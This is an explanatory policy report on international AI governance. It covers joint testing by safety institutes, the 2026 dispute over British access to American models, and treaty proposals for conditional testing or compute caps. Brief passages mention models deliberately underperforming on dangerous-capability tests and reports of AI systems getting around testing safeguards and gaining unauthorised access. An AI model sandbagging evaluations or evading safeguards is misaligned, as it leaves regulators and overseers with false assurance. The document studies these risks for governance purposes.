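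The Intercode tests show how easily two honest testers could report different results from the same records. Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others. If it solved a puzzle in three attempts out of ten, one institute might count that as 30% of a success. Another might count it as a full success, since an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

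The division of labour also matters for any plan to accept one another's results. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in the three exercises:

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, wholly or partly | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
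| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that an institute can take part in an evaluation without gaining any authority over it. National income does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada's role was much like Kenya's. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and that the reports may leave out some work.

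If the same division continued under mutual recognition, Singapore and the United Kingdom would produce results and Kenya would accept them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more and take longer but give more members the practice they need to check a result.

### What mutual recognition would require

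A joint testing exercise produces a report that no government has to act on. Under mutual recognition, country B would let country A's model into its market, or refrain from countermeasures, because A's institute had passed the model. B would need an agreed standard, a way to know that A's testers were competent and independent, and a rule for when the two institutes disagreed.

To share a standard, the institutes would have to agree on the questions or the method for writing them, the number of attempts, the tools, how to count successes, and what score is considered dangerous. They would also need to specify elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Otherwise an institute could follow the procedure and still report a reassuring score because it had not tried hard enough. The network's exercises produced useful advice on several of these points, such as running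 quick trials to find good settings before the full test, but did not set a pass mark for releasing a model.

**Accreditation of testers.** An accreditor would have to examine the institutes. It could start from AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI companies' systems, which requires that evaluators have enough model access, computing power and time, and that they be free to choose their methods and present their results. The accreditor could check whether a country's institute met these conditions and whether its government could suppress a finding. ICAO already audits aviation authorities in a similar way, so the accreditor might become a small version of the international agency that the network was supposed to make unnecessary.

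A network of national institutes would need a rule for handling disagreements between their results. Suppose the agreed limit is 20% on a set of hard virology questions, and country A allows country B's institute to submit its own questions to the model. Each institute draws 200 questions from the same large pool. A's institute reports 34 correct answers (17%), and B's reports 48 (24%). This difference could arise without either institute cheating, since chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in twelve.

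If A's own institute has the final say, the model passes. If the institutes pool their answers, the score is 20.5% and the model narrowly fails. If the higher score counts, the model clearly fails, but B could then block A's models by testing more harshly than A does. A and B could ask a third institute to repeat the test, if they can find one they both trust and A will give it access.

The American and British institutes came closer to sharing responsibility in November 2024, when they exchanged results on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model both had tested before release. However, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Running different tests is a sensible way to cover more risks with limited staff, but it does not show whether either institute would have got the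 other's results.

### Plans for a common framework

The plan that deals most directly with recognition would work through the UN. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a roadmap for the annual Global Dialogue that the UN General Assembly set up alongside its scientific panel. Two of the roadmap's six annexes would concern testing.

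The first annex would be a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with common methods and risk categories, disclosure thresholds, and minimum transparency requirements. The UN's scientific panel and national regulators would develop it together, drawing on work by the International Telecommunication Union and the G7. Another annex would set a minimum documentation standard and offer governments templates for mutual recognition. States could keep different laws as long as officials could work out which requirements were equivalent.

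Camelli and de Mooij allow 24 months for the whole process: six for consultation, twelve for thematic discussions and six to produce a text for the General Assembly. Every state, including China, already has a seat at the UN, which gives this route a clear advantage over the existing network.

However, the proposal would require the UN bodies it relies on to do more than they were set up to do. Governments created the Dialogue as an informal forum that meets for two days a year and does not negotiate, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij want the scientific panel to validate safety data and define evaluation protocols, but its mandate is to summarise existing research. They leave the contents of the annexes to later negotiation, so the hard choices about pass marks and disputed results remain open.

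Other proposals would build on the institutes more directly. Belfield treats their network as an early phase of his proposed agency, and OpenAI has suggested linking the US centre with its counterparts abroad. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the United Kingdom to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In September 2026 the British institute's access to American models came into question.

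### The block on British access in 2026

Testing a closed model before release still requires the developer's consent. Even the American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to certain organisations in the United States. The British institute did not get to test it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

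Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed the report and said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

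Mint describes this as a request to wait, though some news reports called it a ban. The companies still had a strong reason to comply. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, they had to choose between disappointing the British institute and displeasing the White House. Anthropic appears to have complied, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as soon as possible.

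Within weeks, the administration had dropped its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister who had lobbied for the change, confirmed that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

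The known effect on testing was limited. The institute did not test Mythos 5.1, but it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out the British. OpenAI and Anthropic released three more models on 22 September. Neither company replied when ITPro asked them to confirm the reports.

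The episode is more worrying for the network than for the British institute. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, is a close American ally and has the best-funded institute of its kind. If a request from one White House office can delay its work, Kenya or France can't count on better treatment. Under mutual recognition, the British could have relied on an American result for Mythos 5.1, but they would have had the same difficulty B had with A, because they would have been accepting a score from a government that was keeping them from checking it.

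### Speed, treaties and secrets

A network can start work sooner than an agency. The members agreed to form the network in May 2024 and had results from a joint test by November. The IAEA, by contrast, had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on the basis for today's nuclear inspections. An AI agency that took as long would start by evaluating models very different from those its founders had in mind.

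The network also needed no treaty, so no parliament had to ratify one, but members can reduce their participation whenever they like. The United States chaired the network at its founding, but it contributed only comments on the cybersecurity analysis to the multilingual exercise and did not join the agent exercise. It remains a member, and in the agent exercise the other institutes used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built and published.

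The network's most attractive feature for states with frontier developers is probably that it lets them keep secrets at home. The institutes can exchange methods and scores while their own staff handle the models. The joint exercises were a weak test of this, since nearly all the models were open-weight. The parallel tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are better evidence, but they involved only two close allies.

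Rivals could start the same way the network did. A's and B's institutes could each run an agreed virology test on the same open-weight model and compare their scores. Neither would reveal anything about its own country's best systems, and both would learn whether their methods gave similar results. B would learn from the comparison that A's testers were competent, but not whether they would report honestly on a closed model that B could not examine.

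## Treaties that make testing a condition of development, or cap development outright

If the testing institutes of countries A and B both found that A's newest model could help a novice make a pathogen, the model's developer could still keep training it. A treaty could require A to stop the training.

In March 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Testing institutes would examine every model above a certain size, and states would halt any that posed an unacceptable risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts an agreement that would forbid training above a fixed size, whatever the model could do. MIRI's researchers expect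 that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

### Where the treaty proposals agree and differ

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023. Most start with a compute threshold, because chips are physical goods that governments can find, count and withhold. States would usually revise the threshold as developers learn to do more with less computation. Common requirements above the threshold are tests of the model, protection of its weights and code from theft, and evidence that the developer manages risk well. For evidence of good risk management, researchers use nuclear power as an example, where the IAEA visits plants, reads their procedures and interviews staff about safety.

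The proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger restrictions. According to the review, restrictions start at 10^21 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) and at 10^25 in the proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23. The table compares these figures with those of the IAIO, the MIRI draft and some domestic rules.

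| Proposal or law | Rules start at (FLOP) | Only an international laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | – |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | – | 10^24, with some exceptions |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues (IAIO) | 10^24 | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | – | – |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The testing institutes decide | – | – |
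| EU AI Act | 10^25 | – | – |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 | – | – |

The thresholds in the treaty proposals span a ten-thousandfold range, and most are lower than those in domestic rules. This is partly because a rule that only requires a report can start near the frontier, while a ban has to start below the level at which models become dangerous, and nobody knows what that level is.

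Researchers also disagree about whether regulators should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti argues that a low score on a test of dangerous ability is good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, but that a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts try to do the work with and without the model. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries must. They concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. The dispute matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because training would then stop only if the burden of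 proof were on the developer.

The proposals also differ on legal form. Some authors want a treaty among many states. Others would start with two, and PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and later negotiate detailed protocols, as they did for climate change. Governments could then sign before agreeing on a threshold, but nobody would have to test or stop anything until the protocols were ready.

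### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the testing institutes, which would choose the figure, decide how to count the computation, and revise both. The institutes could also add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and public as well as private developers, which would close the gap that the IAIO leaves for defence projects. Unlike Bilge or Miotti and Wasil, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international laboratory.

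Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model, try to make it misbehave, and examine at least some of its inner workings, perhaps including its weights. They would do this during development, at intervals they had approved, so a developer could not put off the tests until the model was finished.

Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and governance. Other industries have long used such audits, which probably expose fewer secrets than a close examination of the model. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce these audits sooner than the rest of the treaty.

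The institutes could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay below a set level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI developer would find it much harder to estimate the chance that its model helps someone start an epidemic.

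If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state concerned must make sure that the model's development pauses. But Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which is a different standard. If A's institute gives a half-trained model a virology test and gets an ambiguous result, it hasn't found the risk unacceptable, but it isn't convinced that the risk is acceptable either. The proposal does not settle whether training may continue in that case.

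It also leaves open what happens when two institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues want an international network of institutes to oversee the audits, but they expect an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to recognise one another's results, and B would again depend on A's testers. The treaty would still improve B's position, because A would have a legal duty to act on a bad result.

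States would monitor the supply of computing power to find developers who avoid the tests. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much computation they use. Governments would track chip sales through customs and financial records and use overhead imagery to look for data centres. Inspectors could visit sites routinely or at short notice. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might be best placed to carry out these inspections, because it could reduce suspicion between states.

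### From a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap two years before the MIRI draft. Their UN agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, would set up an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), they suggest that the United States and the United Kingdom first adopt national caps. The first country to do so would draft the treaty for others. A multinational consortium would enforce the global cap and be the only body allowed to train the largest models.

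Their starting figure of 10^21 FLOP is very low. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, could perform that much computation in less than a day.

The MIRI draft has higher limits but is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No member may build one or let anyone else in its territory do so. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, Scher and colleagues set limits that they think are well below it:

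- A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This applies to every model built before the agreement starts.
- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, unless it falls under an exception for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing.

The last limit is lower than the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still close to the best in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 existing models above the limit, but nobody could train another general-purpose model of that size. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built.

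#### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. They would update their declarations at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

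The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. An H100 can sustain about 10^15 operations a second under good conditions, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but a forbidden run would take years.

Finding such small clusters would be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A state that hid 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in 12 days and match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about eight months.

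Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips. With today's methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so this would let a company serve its customers but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not verify a group of chips, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also monitor factories so that new chips went straight to declared sites.

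#### Who decides, and what happens to outsiders

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

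Every active decision of the Council needs consensus, including a decision to inspect a suspected site at short notice. While the Council has two members, each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and each would also have to approve the inspectors. The draft tries to compensate by having both countries run their own verification through their intelligence services, and by giving them everything that the technical body learns. The agreement would therefore rely heavily on satellites, spies and informants for verification between its two most important members.

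Other states could join and gain access to AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in member states, but under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

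Members could also act against any state if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. A member that did this would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the Council would review the attack. Members would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. A country outside the agreement would not have made this promise and might well retaliate.

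### Why a cap needs less testing

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance, so an inspector can refuse permission before a dangerous model exists. Under a capability threshold, a developer would have to build at least part of the model before anyone could tell whether it exceeded the limit.

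A compute limit is also harder for a model to evade. A model that recognises a virology test may pass by deliberately giving wrong answers, but it can't change the number of operations used to train it. Inspectors would not need to prove intent either, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Under the MIRI scheme, the technical body could still test lawfully trained models to track how capable models trained with a given amount of computation have become. If models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP began to do what had once taken ten times as much, the body could propose a lower limit. A single misleading test would do less damage than under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because it would be one of many used to adjust a general rule. But if models generally performed below their abilities in tests, the limit would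 stay too high for everyone.

Computation is a poor measure of danger. A large weather-forecasting model might use 2 × 10^24 FLOP and be harmless, whereas a much smaller model trained on certain biological data might be dangerous. The exceptions in the MIRI draft would help with the weather model. Inspectors could examine the biological model's training data, but only if the training run exceeded 10^22 FLOP.

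Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a count of computation should include later training and the computation a model uses when it answers questions. A threshold could instead use the number of a model's parameters, but this tends to rise with training computation and is harder to monitor. It could also use the quality of training data, but there is no agreed way to measure it. PauseAI adds abilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" to its threshold, but admits that this may be hard to enforce.

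Scholefield and colleagues therefore use both measures. Computation determines which models the institutes examine, and the results determine whether work may continue. This avoids banning large models that are harmless, but the treaty cannot be more reliable than the tests.

### One training run under both designs

Suppose a company in A plans to train a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks, and the institutes have set the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Both A and B have joined whichever agreement is in force. Under the MIRI draft, they are the two members of the Council.

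#### Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A's authorities would learn of the run from the company or its cloud provider. The provider must report the computation its customers use, so its report might arrive only after training had begun. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a separate duty for developers to announce a run in advance. Such a duty would matter most for companies that own their chips.

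An accredited auditor would check the company's security and its procedures for managing risk. A's institute would agree on when to test the model, perhaps after 4 × 10^23 FLOP, after 8 × 10^23 and at the end. At the first test the model might be poor at virology, and training would continue. If the model gave expert answers at the second test, the institute could ask for a safety case, and the company might reply that its filters block dangerous questions. The institute would then have to judge whether users could get around the filters and what would happen if someone stole the weights.

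If the institute found the risk unacceptable, A's government would have to halt the run. If it found the risk acceptable, the company could finish the model. B would receive the result but might have no way to check it.

#### Under the MIRI draft

A would have to forbid the run because it exceeds 10^24 FLOP, even if every expert thought the model harmless. Nobody would test the model. The company could apply for an exception, but would probably not get one for a general-purpose model.

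It could also cut the run to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A would then report the plan to the technical body before training began, including the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff could read the material at the company's site. Inspectors from A and B would both have to attend in person and approve the run in writing. They would check that the company used only methods on an approved list. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, but they could not take data away.

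During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. It could also test the finished model. A run below the ban's threshold would therefore receive some of the same scrutiny as under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but B's own inspector would see the work and could stop it.

This would give B far more assurance but increase A's risk of losing secrets. The draft does not let the technical body withhold information from either of the two leading members, so B's government could apparently ask for any copy of A's training code that the body kept. Reading the code only at A's site would reduce that risk, but B's inspector might still remember a useful idea.

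### Algorithms that need less computation

Better algorithms would soon weaken the limits in the MIRI draft. In the shorter version of their paper, presented in 2026, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in three days, and the MIRI draft would not require it to be monitored.

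Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

Most authors reply that states should revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would do so at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. But each reduction brings in smaller clusters, which are harder to find. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

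Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computation alone would let AI advance through better algorithms, so they would also restrict research, though they regret doing so. Treaty members would forbid or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as drug discovery.

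This would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and suggests that intelligence agencies could follow many of them. But it counts about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences, and concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

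Another way around the limit is to let an existing model use more computation when it answers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken the agreement. They believe the agreement would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but might not be if governments waited. AI companies have released several generations of models since then, so by that reasoning the draft probably offers less protection now.

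### Inspecting a ban, and trusting a rival

Testing a country's model requires access to that model, whereas confirming that the country is obeying a ban requires knowing what all its large computing clusters are doing, including some that belong to its armed forces. Scher and colleagues allow for automated checks in place of foreign visitors, which military and intelligence agencies might accept, but they admit that other members might think this unfair.

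They also reply that without inspections, the chips would have to be destroyed. Chips that could report on their own use would need fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away.

A testing treaty needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty that caps development, because an institute can only examine models it knows about. Scholefield and colleagues therefore rely on customs records, satellite images and inspections, as MIRI does. The MIRI draft goes further mainly by monitoring much smaller clusters and by policing research.

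Rivals might join a treaty and then cheat, so the MIRI draft offers asylum to people who report violations and protection to their families. To discourage withdrawal, it would require a departing state to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. But Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For more assurance, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

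Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. A leader who thinks it would bring victory has a reason to cheat, and one who thinks it is decades away has little reason to accept the agreement's burdens.

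Scher and colleagues acknowledge that those drawbacks are large. The world would give up useful technology, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and verification might leak secrets. Governments could misuse the power to monitor training runs and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or expects safety research to succeed quickly, could reasonably disagree.

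The proposal also accepts that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin to track chips within their own borders. Later they would tell each other about major training runs, then negotiate limits and test verification methods together. In contrast, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends against smaller steps that let research and development continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

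Scholefield and colleagues think governments may act only after AI has done visible harm, so they want companies to report incidents. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract members.

### A treaty for extreme risks only

States might accept binding rules more readily if the rules were narrower. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026), founder of the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, asks whether international coordination can survive the rise of "sovereign AI", the wish of many states to control their own systems. He proposes a three-layer architecture that treats extreme risks separately from sovereignty and access.

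A treaty limited to extreme risks could bind member countries on models that help people make pathogens, and leave each country to set its own rules on privacy, copyright or political speech. Bank regulators made a comparable choice after the 2008 financial crisis, when they required extra capital from the largest international banks, whose failure could spread across borders, but not from the thousands of smaller ones.

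The idea has some political support in Switzerland, which is preparing to host an AI summit in 2027. In October 2026 the Swiss Parliament backed minimum standards on extreme AI risks, according to ICT4Peace's *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks*.

But a narrow treaty would still need a way to decide which models it covered. Regulators can identify a large bank from its accounts and its dealings with other banks, but somebody would have to test a model to learn whether it poses an extreme risk.

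## The September 2026 call by 22 leaders for an institution under the United Nations

Researchers and campaigners wrote the treaty drafts, and no government has adopted one. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders prepared to gather at the UN in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The short appeal, from 22 leaders, asks UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI.

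The signatories write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they give this as a reason for acting now. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) connects these incidents with the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the IAEA, but the text the leaders signed is much less specific.

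### What the leaders ask for

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a law can make testing mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to legislate for part of what the leaders ask of companies. Because the request is for testing before deployment, a developer that used a powerful model only in-house might never have to submit it for testing, depending on how a law defined deployment.

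The leaders want common standards and more transparency from governments and regional organisations, including shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Such access would matter to a country like Kenya, whose institute wrote tasks for the testing network's agent exercise but did not run the models.

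The call's request to UN members is the one that could lead to an agency. It asks them to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The proposed IAIO and the Governance Organization proposed by Ho and colleagues would also set standards. The tasks of enabling verification and convening states are vaguer.

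A body meant to "enable verification" could send its own inspectors to A's data centres, or it might only develop the methods or host a neutral site where A and B could run B's questions on A's model. Some press reports made the proposal sound firmer than it is by describing stronger bodies, which the leaders' wording permits but does not require. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would verify compliance, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes one that would set binding standards and carry out checks.

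Few of the earlier designs emphasise convening states. Suppose A's newest model crosses an agreed level of skill in virology. The institution would call A, B and the other members to a meeting, where they might agree on a pause, tighter security for the weights or nothing at all. A would have no prior duty to stop training, so this arrangement requires far less than the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would and is easier for A to accept. The meeting could still be useful to B, which might otherwise learn about the model from a news report or its own spies.

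But the institution can only call the meeting if it knows that the model has crossed the threshold. Somebody has to test the model and report the result, and A's government may prefer to keep a military or commercial advantage secret. So even a body that can only convene meetings would need reliable evaluations, or a requirement that states report them.

### Who signed

The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most of the others are heads of state or government, including those of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission.

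The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The British absence is a little surprising, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. The call remains open to other leaders.

Five of the ten members of the existing testing network are represented among the signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The British and American institutes are among the five that are not. The signatories therefore have some experience of evaluation, but they mostly lack frontier models to evaluate. If they founded an institution by themselves, they could agree on standards and test open-weight models, but to test closed models they would need the consent of companies in countries that had not joined.

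Two of the signatories, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, have some influence over the supply of computing hardware. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the Emirates, which Belfield thought might resent his chip agreement, are a large buyer of advanced chips. By signing, both countries showed that they are willing at least to discuss an institution, though nothing in the call links it to trade.

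UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the day it was launched, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A few days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. His support helps keep the idea on the UN's agenda, but only the member states can create the institution.

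### What the call leaves open

The call is not binding and does not itself establish an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate nearly everything that distinguishes the earlier designs from one another:

- The thresholds. The leaders refer to capability thresholds but name no capability and no level. One government might want a meeting when a model can help a novice to make a pathogen, and another when it can help a trained biologist. Those levels could be many months apart.
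- The testers. "Qualified evaluators" could be the institution's own staff, national institutes or private firms. If A's institute tested A's model, B would be back where it started.
- Access to models. "Sufficient" access might mean an API or the weights themselves, and developers will probably prefer to offer only the API.
- Enforcement. There is no penalty for a company that refuses a test or for a state that ignores a meeting. The call also has no equivalent of the IAIO's trade restrictions.
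- Funding. An international body that tested models itself, and also helped countries in every region to do so, would probably need more money than the British institute, and the call has no budget or list of contributors.

A call that specified foreign inspectors or a compute cap would probably have attracted fewer than 22 leaders, and Villalobos and Maas had recommended agreeing on broad aims first for much the same reason. But because the call is vague, it is hard to tell from a signature what a government would accept. Germany and Kazakhstan can both support exploring an institution while imagining very different ones.

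AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders have chosen the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He argues that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. According to cash.ch, he said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

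Spielkamp is probably right about speed, and laws against hacking are a natural response to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. They are less useful for the problem between A and B. If A's model can help make a pathogen but nobody has yet used it that way, there may be no offence to prosecute. B also can't rely on A's prosecutors to pursue a company that A's government regards as a national asset. Governments could enforce their existing laws while they negotiate.

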